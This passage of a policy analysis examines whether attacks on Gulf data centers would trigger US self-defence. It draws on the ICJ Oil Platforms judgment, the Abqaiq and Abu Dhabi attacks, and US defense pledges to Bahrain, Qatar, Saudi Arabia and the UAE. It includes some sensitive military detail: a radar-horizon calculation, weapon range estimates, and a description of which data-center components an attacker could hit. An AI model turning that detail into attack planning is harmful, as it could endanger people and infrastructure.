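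The International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled by fourteen votes to two that the treaty's exception did not justify the attacks, according to its press release, *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2003). Iran still lost its claim for compensation. Iraqi raids had put the Reshadat platforms out of action before the US attacked them, and a US embargo had ended direct oil imports from Iran before the 1988 attacks, so the attacks interrupted no trade between the two countries. Bekker (2003), in *The World Court Finds that U.S. Attacks on Iranian Oil Platforms*, concluded that the United States had used force unlawfully but had not violated the treaty.

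According to the full judgment, published by WorldCourts, a successful claim of self-defence required the United States to show that someone had attacked it, that Iran was responsible, and that the attack was grave enough to count as an "armed attack". It also had to show that its response was necessary and proportionate, and that the platforms were legitimate military targets.

The United States had also described attacks on other countries' ships, but it did not claim to be defending those countries. The Court noted that collective self-defence would have required a request from the state that regarded itself as the victim, a rule it took from its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States. The rule makes it harder for a powerful state to announce that a neighbor has been attacked and go to war on its behalf uninvited.

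The United States had difficulty proving who had fired on the Sea Isle City. It had not recovered fragments of the missile. It offered satellite pictures of alleged Iranian launch sites, which the Court found too unclear, and testimony from a Kuwaiti officer who had seen a missile pass overhead. He gave his statement ten years later, and its Arabic version omitted the missile's direction. The United States also cited a threat by Ali Khamenei, then Iran's president, to attack it if it did not leave the region. The Court answered that a general threat did not prove that Iran had carried out a particular attack three months later. The Court did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq had fired the missile, because the burden of proof was on the United States.

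The Court also considered whether the incidents would have amounted to an armed attack on the United States if Iran had been responsible. In answering, it took into account flag, ownership and the attacker's aim.

| Ship | Nationality | Incident | The Court's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgeton | US flag, formerly Kuwaiti | Mine, July 1987 | No proof that anyone laid the mine to harm American ships |
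| Texaco Caribbean | American-owned, foreign flag | Mine, August 1987 | Not in itself an attack on the United States |
| Sea Isle City | US flag, formerly Kuwaiti | Missile in Kuwaiti waters, October 1987 | Iran's responsibility unproven; a missile fired from so far away could not have been aimed at this particular ship |
| USS Samuel B. Roberts | US warship | Mine, April 1988 | Mining one warship might be enough, but Iran's responsibility unproven |

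The ruling on the Texaco Caribbean is the most relevant to a company with property abroad. In one sentence, the Court reasoned that the ship, "whatever its ownership, was not flying a United States flag", so an attack on it was not "in itself" an attack on the United States. The words "in itself" allow that other facts might connect an attack on the same ship to the state. But the Court then considered together all the incidents up to the first American attack on the platforms, on 19 October 1987. Even assuming that Iran was behind them all, it did not find an armed attack.

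The evidence on the Roberts came closer to proving that Iran was responsible. Navy divers and allied minesweepers had found mines nearby with serial numbers matching those of mines American forces had earlier found aboard an Iranian vessel. The judgment describes this evidence as "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

Even with better proof, the United States would have lost on necessity. It had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines and attacks on shipping, but there was no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms. The Court took this as a sign that attacking the platforms had not been necessary. It also noted that the Americans had attacked one platform in October 1987 as a "target of opportunity", without having identified it beforehand as a military target. The October 1987 attack might have been proportionate if it had been necessary, but Praying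 Mantis was not a proportionate response to one damaged warship and no deaths. A government that wants to respond to an attack on a data center by striking a drone base, for example, would therefore have a better case if it had already complained about that base.

### The American objections

The State Department's Legal Adviser, William Taft, published a reply to the judgment, and *U.S. Reaction to ICJ Judgment in Iranian Oil Platforms Case* (2004) reprinted part of it. Taft disagreed with the Court about how grave an attack must be, about the attacks on the ships, and about necessity and proportionality. The paper gave his official title and had no disclaimer that the views were personal, so readers can reasonably take it as the government's position.

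The dispute over how grave an attack must be to justify self-defence matters most for data centers, because an occasional drone strike on a cooling plant would fall in the disputed area. Zweifach (2013), in *Plugging the Gap*, reports that the United States holds that self-defence may be available against any illegal use of force, while the Court reserves it for the gravest kinds. Zweifach calls the difference a "force gap", in which a state can suffer violence and have no lawful military response, and argues that this encourages attackers to stay just below the threshold. Beer, in *Regulating Armed Reprisals*, similarly objects that the Court makes the victim bear the harm of small attacks, and observes that the United States and other prominent states respond to them with force anyway. The opposing worry is that without a threshold, any border shooting could become a legal ground for war.

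Judges Buergenthal and Kooijmans objected to a formal ruling on self-defence in a case about a commercial treaty, while Judge Simma took the contrary view, according to Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado (2018) in *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003*. *The Oil Platforms Case*, an academic critique, concludes that the Court should not have handled the case as it did and that it then dealt inadequately with self-defence. These criticisms make the judgment a weaker guide, mainly on gravity and proportionality. The rule that a victim state must ask for help is older than the judgment and does not depend on it.

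### Whose right of self-defence an attack on a data center triggers

A missile that hits a data center in Abu Dhabi hits Emirati territory, whoever owns the building, so the UAE would be the obvious victim and could defend itself if the attack was grave enough. Destroying a whole cloud region would probably qualify, but damaging one generator might not. The Court has never quantified the damage required.

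The United States could join in collective self-defence once the UAE considered itself attacked and asked for help. A government can make such a request within hours, but it may not want to, for example if it hopes to keep talking to Tehran. If it played down the damage instead, the United States would need its own claim of self-defence.

American ownership of a data center would do little to make an attack on it an attack on the United States. On the Court's reasoning, an Amazon data center in the UAE resembles the Texaco Caribbean, since it belongs to Americans but has no American nationality. Ownership does matter for compensation, because a state can bring an international claim on behalf of a company that has its nationality. But in the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, the Court held that this right normally belongs to the state where the company is incorporated, not the state its shareholders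 come from. Silver Lake's stake in G42 would therefore not normally let Washington claim for damage to G42's buildings. Washington may face the same difficulty if an American firm holds its Gulf data centers through a local subsidiary.

The American military's rules give ownership more weight. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for military lawyers, says that "national self-defense" covers the United States, its forces and, "in certain circumstances", the property of US persons and American commercial assets. Defending foreigners and their property is collective self-defense, which only the president or the defense secretary can authorize. Defending chips that belong to Oracle could therefore count as national self-defense, while defending a G42 building next door would be collective self-defense. The rules set out what American forces may do, but they do not require anyone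 to defend Oracle and cannot change what other states accept as lawful.

The legal case also depends heavily on where the Americans use force. If an American battery shoots down a drone over Abu Dhabi with Emirati consent, it is helping the UAE protect its own airspace, and few governments would object. Bombing the launch site in Iran needs a much stronger justification, and the Oil Platforms judgment is about attacks of that sort.

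### Could anything do for a building what a flag did for a ship?

A building in Abu Dhabi cannot be reflagged as American the way a ship can, because no country keeps a register for that. Land rented to a foreign government usually remains the host state's territory, and so does an embassy, including a digital one. Turning G42 into an American company, as the 2026 export rule encourages, would be the easiest change to arrange. But it would change only the owner's nationality, and the Texaco Caribbean's American ownership did not make an attack on the ship an attack on the United States.

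The United States would have a stronger claim to self-defence in its own name if an attack on a data center hit American troops or military equipment, because the Court was open to the idea that an attack on a single warship could justify self-defence. But stationing troops or equipment there would also give Iran a stronger argument that the data center was a lawful military target.

The nearest substitute for a flag is probably a written agreement between the host and the United States. The host could consent in advance to American forces defending named sites, promise to request help promptly after an attack, and agree to share radar records and wreckage. This would deal with the need for a request and some of the problems of proof. It would not turn a minor attack into a grave one. The host could also withdraw its consent, whereas a reflagged ship remained American on the high seas without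 further permission from Kuwait.

Reflagging achieved less in law than it seems to have promised. The Sea Isle City flew the American flag, and the United States still could not show that Iran had attacked it. The new flag was more useful in practice, because it gave the Navy a reason to escort the ship. Warships can escort a convoy for the length of a voyage, but a data center needs protection around the clock for as long as it operates.

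A building also differs from a ship in ways that would help the United States in court. It stays at a known address, so an attacker can hardly say that a precise strike was meant for something else, and investigators can collect wreckage from the ground. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed responsibility for the 2026 strikes on Amazon, which is much better evidence than Khamenei's general threat in 1987. The United States would still have to show that an attack aimed at Amazon was an attack on the country itself, and a public statement from the attacker saying so would help.

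The judgment nevertheless fits the 2026 strikes poorly. In 1987 the United States was not a party to the war between Iran and Iraq, and it could lawfully strike Iranian platforms only if it had itself suffered an armed attack. When Iran hit Amazon's data centers, American forces were already bombing Iran, so any legal basis for that campaign had to come from events before 28 February. The judgment is a better guide to an attack in peacetime, when the United States would have to justify its first strike to the Security Council.

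## Abqaiq, 2019, and Abu Dhabi, 2022: two attacks on American partners

Drones and missiles hit Saudi oil plants in September 2019, and in January 2022 the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, attacked a fuel depot and the airport in Abu Dhabi. In 1987 some of the ships had at least flown the American flag, but these sites belonged to the host states, and no treaty obliged the United States to defend them. Until 2026 these attacks were the best available evidence of how the United States would respond to an attack on a Gulf partner's most valuable buildings.

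### The Carter Doctrine

The best-known American commitment to the Gulf is one sentence in *The State of the Union Address* (Carter, 1980). Carter told Congress that the United States would repel any attempt by an "outside force" to gain control of the Persian Gulf region, by military force if necessary. Soviet troops had just invaded Afghanistan, and Carter pointed out that they were now within 300 miles of the Indian Ocean and close to the Strait of Hormuz, in a region with more than two-thirds of the world's exportable oil.

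Carter's sentence covers less than people often assume. Iran is a Gulf state, so it is hard to call an outside force, and a raid on a refinery is not an attempt to gain control of the region. Carter did not name any Gulf government that the United States would defend, though he did reaffirm a 1959 agreement to help Pakistan resist aggression.

Gulf rulers came to expect more than this because the United States went further than the text. President Reagan said in 1981 that he would not let Saudi Arabia go the way of Iran. The US Navy escorted Kuwaiti tankers from 1987, and in 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq, another Gulf state, out of Kuwait. By 2019 officials and commentators commonly described a bargain in which the Gulf monarchies kept oil flowing and bought American weapons in return for American protection. The two sides had never put that bargain into a treaty, so each could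 interpret its scope differently.

### The attack of 14 September 2019

Abqaiq, in eastern Saudi Arabia, is the largest oil stabilization plant in the world. It removes gas, water and sulfur from crude oil before the oil goes to refineries and tankers. It can handle about 7 million barrels a day, roughly 7 percent of world production. The state oil company, Saudi Aramco, owns the plant and also runs the Khurais oil field farther southwest.

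UN investigators visited Abqaiq and Khurais within a week. Gunaratne, Himmiche and colleagues (2020), in *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen*, counted at least 25 weapons. Four cruise missiles hit Khurais between 3:31 and 3:48 in the morning, and 18 drones hit Abqaiq between 3:41 and 3:50. Three more missiles crashed in the desert, and at least some of them had probably been heading for Abqaiq. The drones were accurate enough to hit nine of Abqaiq's 11 separator tanks, and the missiles hit four of the five processing towers at Khurais, each in precisely the same spot. Aramco's output of 9.8 million barrels a day fell overnight by 5.7 million, about 5 percent of world production.

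There is no public evidence that Saudi air defenses shot down any of the weapons. Abqaiq had short-range batteries nearby, and the kingdom owned American Patriot systems, but Patriot crews mainly watch for aircraft and ballistic missiles at high altitude, and each radar covers only a sector of the sky. The weapons came from the north. Gunaratne and colleagues thought neither Aramco nor the government had seriously expected an air attack from Yemen, more than 1,000 kilometers to the south.

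They also flew low, which sharply limits the warning that a radar on the ground can give. A radar cannot see past the curve of the Earth. With the usual allowance for the way air bends radio waves, it can see a target at a distance of up to about

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometers, h₁ is the height of the antenna and h₂ the height of the target, both in meters. Suppose that the antenna stands 10 meters above flat desert and a missile approaches at 50 meters. Then d is about 42 kilometers, and a cruise missile flying at 735 kilometers an hour covers that distance in less than three and a half minutes. The crew has to notice it, decide that it is hostile and fire in that time. Lifting the radar to 3,000 meters, on an aircraft or a balloon, increases d to about 255 kilometers and the warning to about 21 minutes. The same geometry applies to a data center on flat ground near the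 coast.

The damage was short-lived. Saudi Arabia drew on its oil stocks to make up the shortfall and promised repairs by the end of September. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose by almost 15 percent on the first day of trading after the attack but had lost nearly all that gain by the end of the month. In early October, the Saudi energy minister announced that production capacity had fully recovered.

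### Who launched it

The Houthis claimed the attack within hours. They had been fighting a Saudi-led coalition in Yemen since 2015, and their spokesman said they had sent ten drones. The claim was somewhat plausible, because a month earlier Houthi drones had reached the Saudi oil field at Shaybah, also more than 1,000 kilometers from their territory. Drones of the type that hit Abqaiq had struck two Saudi pumping stations in May, and missiles of the type that hit Khurais had struck a Saudi airport in June and August.

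The Shaybah drones were a different model, however, and Gunaratne and colleagues concluded that the weapons used in September could not have flown from Yemen. They estimated each weapon's range by dividing its fuel capacity by its engine's rate of fuel use to get its flight time, then multiplying that by its speed.

| Weapon | Fuel (liters) | Fuel burned | Time in the air | Speed (km/h) | Range (km) | Distance to fly from Houthi territory (km) |
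|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, one tank | 25 | 8.2 liters an hour | about 3 hours | 180–210 | 540–630 | 1,200, to Abqaiq |
| Drone, with a possible second tank | 35 | 8.2 liters an hour | about 4¼ hours | 180–210 | 760–900 | 1,200, to Abqaiq |
| Cruise missile | 212 | 3.12 liters a minute | 68 minutes | 735 | about 800 | 1,000, to Khurais |

The investigators called this a very rough estimate, but it would have to be badly wrong for the Houthi claim to be true. The missile would have needed a quarter more range, and the drone a third more even with the second tank, of which they found no trace. Both would also have needed extra fuel to circle around and approach from the north, as the impact points and a surveillance camera at Khurais indicate they did.

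Ruling out Yemen does not establish where the weapons came from. An analysis from the Washington Institute put the drones' maximum range much lower, at about 280 kilometers, and listed several possible launch points, including Saudi territory, a vessel in the Gulf, Iran's Farsi Island and an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) base on the Iranian coast about 306 kilometers from Abqaiq.

Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, blamed Iran on the day of the attack. On 18 September Saudi Arabia displayed the debris and called the attack "unquestionably sponsored by Iran", but did not say where the weapons were launched. Britain, France and Germany blamed Iran on 23 September. The UN investigators published their findings in January 2020 but did not blame Iran, according to The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report*. In June 2020, nine months after the attack, the United Nations assessed the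 missiles and drones as Iranian in origin in *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2020). Parts of the missiles' fuel system had gone to Iran from abroad in March 2018, and an ignition coil from one of the drones had gone there in 2016. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, dismissed the evidence as forged, according to Crisis Group, a conflict-research organization.

Because Iran also supplied the Houthis, where the weapons were made was weaker evidence of who attacked than where they were launched. The American government said it had better intelligence on the launch but did not publish enough for outsiders to check, so for months anyone who wanted to wait had a reason to. An attacker can gain the same delay after striking a data center by letting an allied militia claim the strike.

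### The American response

On 15 September President Trump wrote that the United States was "locked and loaded depending on verification". But he added in the same post that he was waiting to hear whom the Saudis blamed and "under what terms we would proceed" (Fortune, 2019).

A day later, reporters asked Trump whether he had promised to protect the Saudis. He said he had not, and that the attack "wasn't an attack on us" (Trump, 2019, *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Crown Prince Salman*). He added that the United States would certainly help, and that the Saudis understood they would have to pay. He also played down the economic harm, saying that oil had gone up by only five dollars and that America was now the world's largest producer of oil and gas. In 1980 Carter had been threatening to ration gasoline, so the American interest behind the doctrine had weakened a good deal by 2019.

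On 20 September the administration imposed sanctions on Iran's central bank and its National Development Fund. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said this would cut off Tehran's last source of funds, according to The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iran's Central Bank*. But earlier U.S. sanctions had already restricted the central bank, so the added economic harm to Iran was probably modest. Trump said the same day that restraint "shows far more strength", as quoted in RFE/RL's *U.S. Slaps 'Highest Sanctions Ever' On Iran After Saudi Oil Attack* (2019).

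On 26 September the Pentagon announced that it would then send air defenses at Saudi Arabia's invitation, consisting of a Patriot battery, four Sentinel radars and about 200 support personnel. The Department of Defense's *DOD Statement on Deployment of U.S. Forces and Equipment* (2019) describes their task as protecting "critical military and civilian infrastructure". The Pentagon chose the radar in direct response to the September attack. A Sentinel can detect drones and cruise missiles 75 kilometers away, according to Dahlgren's *US Deploying Air and Missile Defenses to Saudi Arabia* (2019), although the horizon shortens that range for anything flying very low.

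A larger deployment followed on 11 October. Arab News' *US deploying 3,000 more troops to Saudi Arabia* (2019) lists two more Patriot batteries, a THAAD system for intercepting ballistic missiles, and two fighter squadrons. By then the United States had added about 14,000 troops to the region since May. Mark Esper, the defense secretary, warned Iran "do not strike another sovereign state", as quoted by Crisis Group, and said the United States would respond if it did. This was a clearer warning than any Washington had given over Saudi oil before the attack.

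The last reported measure was a secret cyber operation aimed at Iran's ability to spread propaganda. Two American officials told Reuters in October that the United States had carried it out in late September. Iran's communications minister mocked the report. If the operation happened, Iran may have learned something about American resolve, but a secret operation could hardly have reassured the Saudis, who wanted a visible response.

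### Did the guarantee fail?

The attack cut the output of the world's largest oil exporter by more than half, and the American government blamed Iran, but Iran suffered no visible military retaliation. Critics of the response questioned what four decades of American protection covered if it did not cover Abqaiq. Analysts quoted by Fortune warned that doing nothing could lead Iran and its allied militias to believe they could strike with impunity.

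The United States also had reasons not to strike Iran. It had no treaty with Saudi Arabia that required it to fight, the attack killed no Americans, and the oil was flowing again within weeks. Bombing Iran would have risked a war in which Saudi oil plants were the easiest targets. The Saudis saw this too, and Adel al-Jubeir, their minister of state for foreign affairs, told CNN's *Connect the World* (2019) on 22 September, "We don't want war". He said it would be an act of war if the attack had been launched from Iranian territory, which left his government free not to reach that conclusion. There is no public record of Saudi Arabia asking the United States to strike Iran in its defense, and without such a request, collective self-defense would have had little legal basis.

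The case for restraint is stronger if we consider only September 2019. Trump broke no written promise, and it is hard to name a military strike that would have left Saudi Arabia safer that autumn. Aaron David Miller of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Fortune that there was no great response available. But the critics were right that restraint weakened later deterrence, and Trump made this worse by threatening force on Sunday and denying any commitment on Monday. In the earlier inequality, the new batteries lowered p, the chance that another attack would get through, while the President's remarks probably lowered Iran's estimate of r, the extra chance of retaliation.

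A comparison with other attacks from the period helps to separate American property from American lives.

| Attack | What the attacker hit or aimed at | Americans killed | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran shoots down a surveillance drone, June 2019 | US military property | None | Trump approves air strikes, then cancels them; reported cyber operation |
| Abqaiq and Khurais, September 2019 | Saudi state property | None | Sanctions, air defenses and troops; reported cyber operation |
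| Rockets hit a base in Iraq, December 2019 | Iraqi base housing US forces | One contractor | Air strikes on the militia that Washington blamed |
| Houthi attacks on Abu Dhabi, January 2022 | Emirati property, and a base housing US forces | None | Interceptors, a warship and fighter aircraft; no strikes on the Houthis |

In 2019 Trump declined to bomb Iran over the loss of an American military drone that cost more than $100 million, but he bombed an Iranian-backed militia over the death of one contractor. After that militia's supporters attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, he ordered the killing of Qassem Soleimani, a senior Iranian general, in January 2020. These responses don't fit well with research on tripwires, which found that American deaths seldom force a president to escalate. Four incidents under two presidents are too few to settle the question, and the embassy attack may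 have mattered more than the contractor's death. Still, the pattern is discouraging for a company hoping that the value of its chips would lead the US Air Force to intervene.

### Abu Dhabi, January 2022

Gunaratne and colleagues warned in a 2020 report that the Houthis could reach the UAE. On 17 January 2022, Houthi drones and missiles hit fuel trucks and a building site at Abu Dhabi's airport, killing three people and injuring six, although Emirati defenses intercepted some of the weapons. The UAE had withdrawn most of its troops from Yemen in 2019 but still backed local forces there, which had just driven the Houthis out of several districts.

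The Houthis claimed the Abu Dhabi attack, and the claim was credible, so nobody had to work out who was responsible. The Saudi-led coalition, to which the UAE belonged, responded with heavy air strikes on Yemen. The UAE could punish the Houthis itself, or at least help to, while Saudi Arabia could not do the same to Iran in 2019.

A week later the Houthis fired two ballistic missiles at Abu Dhabi. American troops at Al Dhafra, an Emirati air base, took shelter while US Patriot crews fired interceptors alongside the Emiratis. Neither missile got through. A third attack came on 31 January, during a visit by Israel's president, and the UAE intercepted that missile too. On 1 February the United States announced that it would send a guided-missile destroyer and F-22 fighters. The first F-22s landed on 12 February, almost four weeks after the deaths in the first attack.

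The American response was stronger than it had been after Abqaiq. American soldiers fired to defend an Emirati city as well as themselves, and they did so within minutes because the batteries were already there. Yet Emirati leaders considered the response slow and weak. They had wanted the United States to put the Houthis back on its list of foreign terrorist organizations, which the Biden administration did not do, and they resented how long senior American officials took to visit. In March, according to American press reports, Secretary of State Antony Blinken apologized for the delay to Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, then Abu Dhabi's crown prince. The Emirati ambassador in Washington said publicly that the relationship was going through a stress test.

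Americans could point to the intercepted missiles as proof that the partnership worked. But three people had died in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE had to repair its reputation as a safe place for foreign business, so the Emiratis also cared about how quickly and publicly the United States supported them. A country that hosts data centers also needs foreign customers to believe it is safe, and would probably judge its protector in the same way.

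### What the governments changed

Saudi Arabia turned to diplomacy soon after the Abqaiq attack. The Houthis publicly offered a ceasefire within a week, and Gunaratne and colleagues found no reported Houthi missile or drone attacks on the kingdom in October and November 2019, while coalition air strikes on Yemen fell sharply. The two sides released prisoners, and in November a Saudi deputy defense minister traveled to Oman, reportedly for talks with the Houthis. The Houthis were attacking Saudi oil sites again well before a UN-brokered truce in April 2022. Saudi Arabia also began talks with Iran in Baghdad in 2021, and in March 2023 the two countries agreed in Beijing to restore diplomatic relations.

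The UAE had started earlier, sending a coast guard delegation to Tehran in July 2019, two months before Abqaiq, after attacks on tankers off its own coast. In August 2022 it announced that it was returning its ambassador to Iran after more than six years. The Abqaiq and Abu Dhabi attacks were only part of the reason for this outreach, since both governments also wanted to end an expensive war in Yemen. But the attacks made relying on Washington alone look riskier, and Emirati officials began to press for a written American commitment.

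In 2021 the Pentagon withdrew the Patriot batteries and the THAAD system it had sent to Saudi Arabia, although Houthi attacks on the kingdom were continuing. In 2022 the United States approved the sale of more Patriot missiles to Saudi Arabia and THAAD missiles to the UAE. A host can keep a system it has bought even when the United States needs its own batteries elsewhere. Bahrain had signed an agreement to buy its first Patriot system on the day of Trump's remarks in 2019, and its crown prince said that it "couldn't have come at a better time".

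### Oil and compute as things to defend

Before the 2026 war, CSIS cited the Aramco attack as a sign of the danger to Gulf data centers. In the war's first week, Marks argued in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that the precedent "cuts both ways", because Aramco's spare capacity, experienced staff and reserves had let it recover quickly.

The attackers at Abqaiq ignored hundreds of wells and hit the few tanks and towers through which all the oil had to pass. An attacker could choose targets at a data center in almost the same way, by hitting its substation and cooling plant, which stand outdoors and are easy to find on satellite pictures. The Abqaiq attack was also cheap. Gunaratne and colleagues noted that weapons like those used require only a modest industrial base and imported parts, most of which do not count as weapons or even dual-use goods. By contrast, a single Patriot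 interceptor costs several million dollars.

Recovering from an attack on a data center would be quite different, because computing time can't be stored the way oil can. If Aramco had repaired nothing for two weeks, the world would have lost about 80 million barrels, but the American strategic reserve alone held about 645 million. When a chip sits idle for an hour, that hour of computing is lost. The closest equivalent to an oil reserve is spare chips at another site, but these are expensive to leave unused, so their owners try to keep them in use.

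Replacement oil takes weeks to cross an ocean, but an operator with spare chips in Europe could use them to serve customers in Dubai on the day of an attack. Some computing work is much harder to move. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform, which runs on Microsoft's cloud and G42's technology, provides 950 government services to 2.5 million residents, according to Marks, and has cut offline dealings with the government by 90 percent. A government may not want the records behind these services held abroad, and its citizens would notice an outage at once.

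A damaged data center could take longer to repair than Abqaiq, where Aramco's engineers patched steel tanks and pipes within weeks. Replacement AI chips are subject to American export rules and often to a long waiting list, and large electrical transformers can take more than a year to arrive. Customers might be back online within hours or days while the host's investment lay idle for a year.

Oil also has a world price, so almost every government wanted Abqaiq running again. But a company that lost one AI cluster would suffer far more than its competitors, some of which would gain customers, so fewer outsiders would have a reason to help defend the site. AI companies do rent chips from one another, though, and a big enough loss would push up rental prices everywhere.

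Marks recommends giving large data centers the same layered air defenses that Gulf states already place around their energy and water plants. That is sensible if there are enough air defense batteries, but in 2019 the first American reinforcement for all of Saudi Arabia was a single Patriot battery. A commander with one battery to protect a desalination plant, a refinery and a data center might reasonably give the data center the lowest priority, because it is easier to serve its customers from another country than to supply a city with drinking water from abroad.

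## What the United States has promised the Gulf states that host data centers

After the attacks on Abqaiq and Abu Dhabi, Gulf governments wanted American commitments in writing. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, Bahrain, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE each had some kind of defense document from Washington. How much each document promises has little to do with how much compute the country hosts. Qatar has the strongest published promise, while the UAE, where G42 is building the 5-gigawatt campus, has no published American promise to defend it.

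### Bahrain

Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet and an Amazon cloud region. On 13 September 2023 its crown prince, Salman bin Hamad Al Khalifa, and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, signed a security agreement, C-SIPA. Britain joined in June 2025. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Comprehensive Security Integration and Prosperity Agreement* (2026) reproduces the full text.

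The emergency clause, in Article II, applies to "external aggression or the threat of external aggression" against one of the parties. The parties must then "immediately meet at the most senior levels" and work out a response, which may be economic, military or political. Because a threat is enough, Bahrain could call a meeting as soon as Iran published a list of targets. But the only firm duty is to meet. The parties carry out whatever they decide on together, so the United States would meet its obligation even if that were only a joint statement and some shared intelligence.

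Article II does not mention infrastructure. A separate article on technology covers network security, but only against "inappropriate access to sensitive information", which is similar to the concern about Chinese access in the AI agreements.

The routine parts of C-SIPA may help a data center more than the emergency clause does. The parties agreed to meet regularly to discuss integrating their air and missile defenses, and to coordinate on military matters at least twice a year. Radar data from neighbors could give earlier warning of low-flying weapons like those that hit Abqaiq.

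Congress did not vote on C-SIPA. AGSIW, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, reports in *Bahrain Sets the Pace for Enhanced Gulf Security Cooperation* that American officials described the agreement as legally binding and planned to notify Congress, but held that it "does not cross the threshold of a treaty" and so did not need ratification.

A party to C-SIPA can give notice of withdrawal only after five years, and the withdrawal takes effect six months later. The agreement could not have entered into force before October 2023, so the earliest exit is April 2029, three months after President Trump's term ends. A president who left sooner would breach the agreement, but no court could hear the complaint because the parties agreed to settle disputes only by consultation. A president would not need to leave the agreement to avoid fighting for Bahrain.

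### Two attacks on Qatar, and the order that followed

Qatar came under attack twice in 2025, first from Iran and then from Israel, an American partner. On 23 June Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, the largest American base in the region, in retaliation for American strikes on its nuclear facilities the day before. Iran had signaled the attack in advance, and American and Qatari crews shot down nearly all of the missiles. Nobody was killed. The United States did not strike back, and within hours Trump announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel.

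On 9 September Israel bombed a meeting of senior Hamas officials in Doha, the Qatari capital. They were discussing a proposal for a ceasefire in Gaza that Trump had endorsed, and Qatar had hosted Hamas's office for years at Washington's request. The strike killed six people but missed its targets. The United States did not warn Qatar in advance, and Trump did not clearly condemn the attack. This alarmed the other Gulf states even more than the Iranian missiles had, because hosting the American regional headquarters had not protected Doha from a country that depends on American weapons.

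Qatar responded to the strike by suspending its mediation between Israel and Hamas, which Trump needed for his Gaza plan. It also sent its prime minister to Washington to ask for an Israeli apology and an assurance that the attack would not be repeated. A week after the strike, Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defense agreement with Pakistan. On 29 September, at Trump's insistence, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, telephoned his Qatari counterpart to apologize. Trump released his Gaza plan and signed an executive order on Qatar the same day. The White House posted the order on 1 October, and the Associated Press' *Trump signs EO vowing to defend Qatar* said it was unclear how much weight the pledge would carry.

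Under the White House order *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*, the United States must regard any armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to its own peace and security. It must respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones if necessary. The Pentagon must also keep joint plans with Qatar for a rapid response. The order cites Qatar's hosting of American forces and its work as a mediator as reasons for the guarantee. It does not mention technology or investment, so it does not support the idea that a country can earn protection by hosting compute.

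*Some Questions About Trump’s Order Pledging to Defend Qatar’s Security*, a legal analysis in Just Security, describes the order's commitments as comparable to those in American mutual defense treaties. The commitments go well beyond the earlier American promises to consult with Bahrain and Ukraine. Qatar has made no public promise to defend the United States in return.

The order still leaves a president a lot of room to decide which measures are "appropriate". The American response to the Abqaiq attack, which was sanctions, air defenses and extra troops, would probably have satisfied it. The order also makes no exception for attacks by American partners, so a second Israeli strike on Doha would in principle oblige the United States to defend Qatar against Israel. Just Security has raised the question of what Washington would do in that case, and nobody in the administration has publicly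 answered it.

Congress had no formal part in the Qatar order. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, the Senate resolved that a promise to assist a foreign country with American forces should come only through a treaty, a statute or a resolution of both houses. American defense treaties usually provide that each party will act in accordance with its constitutional processes. The Qatar order omits this phrase, which protects Congress's power to declare war. The lack of congressional approval could weaken deterrence, because an attacker may expect Congress to resist a war it never agreed to.

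CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* points out that any president can revoke the order by signing another. International law might make this harder. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly declaring that it would stop nuclear tests in the Pacific, and Just Security notes that the repeated "shall" in the Qatar order could likewise indicate an intention to be bound. The order's final section weakens this argument because it rules out any legally enforceable right against the United States, although that is a standard clause. The US air base at Al Udeid probably protects Qatar better than international law does. As long as Washington wants the base, a president has a good reason to keep the order, but could still decide not to act on it.

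### Saudi Arabia

Saudi and American officials had expected Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman to get a similar guarantee when he visited Washington in November 2025. Instead, he and Trump signed the Strategic Defense Agreement. The governments published summaries but did not disclose the agreement's full details, as The Nation (2025), a left-wing American magazine, pointed out.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) mentions stronger deterrence but is more specific about business. The strategic defense agreement with Saudi Arabia makes it easier for American defense firms to operate in the kingdom, provides Saudi money to offset American costs, and affirms that Saudi Arabia regards the United States as its main strategic partner. Trump also approved future deliveries of F-35 fighters and the sale of nearly 300 tanks. The fact sheet identifies no attack that would trigger an American response.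 Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia and US sign strategic defense agreement* (2025) is equally general, describing long-term defense cooperation and a shared commitment to regional stability.

Outside observers read much more into the agreement than the official summaries support, though they may be right. The Soufan Center's *Saudi De-Facto Leader MBS Visit Cements Strategic Ties to Washington* (2025) called it an agreement to defend the kingdom against threats, and The Nation saw it as a giant step toward a formal commitment to do so. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, objected that Trump was reportedly offering a security commitment without the Senate's consent. Trump also announced that he would make Saudi Arabia a "major non-NATO ally", a status that makes it easier to buy arms but does not oblige the United States to defend the holder.

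### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE's arrangements are older and more numerous. According to the UAE Embassy's *UAE-US Security Relationship*, a 1994 defense cooperation agreement allows for joint exercises, arms transfers and the storage of American military equipment in the country, and an updated agreement came into force in 2019. President Biden named the UAE a "major defense partner" in 2024, a title only India had held before.

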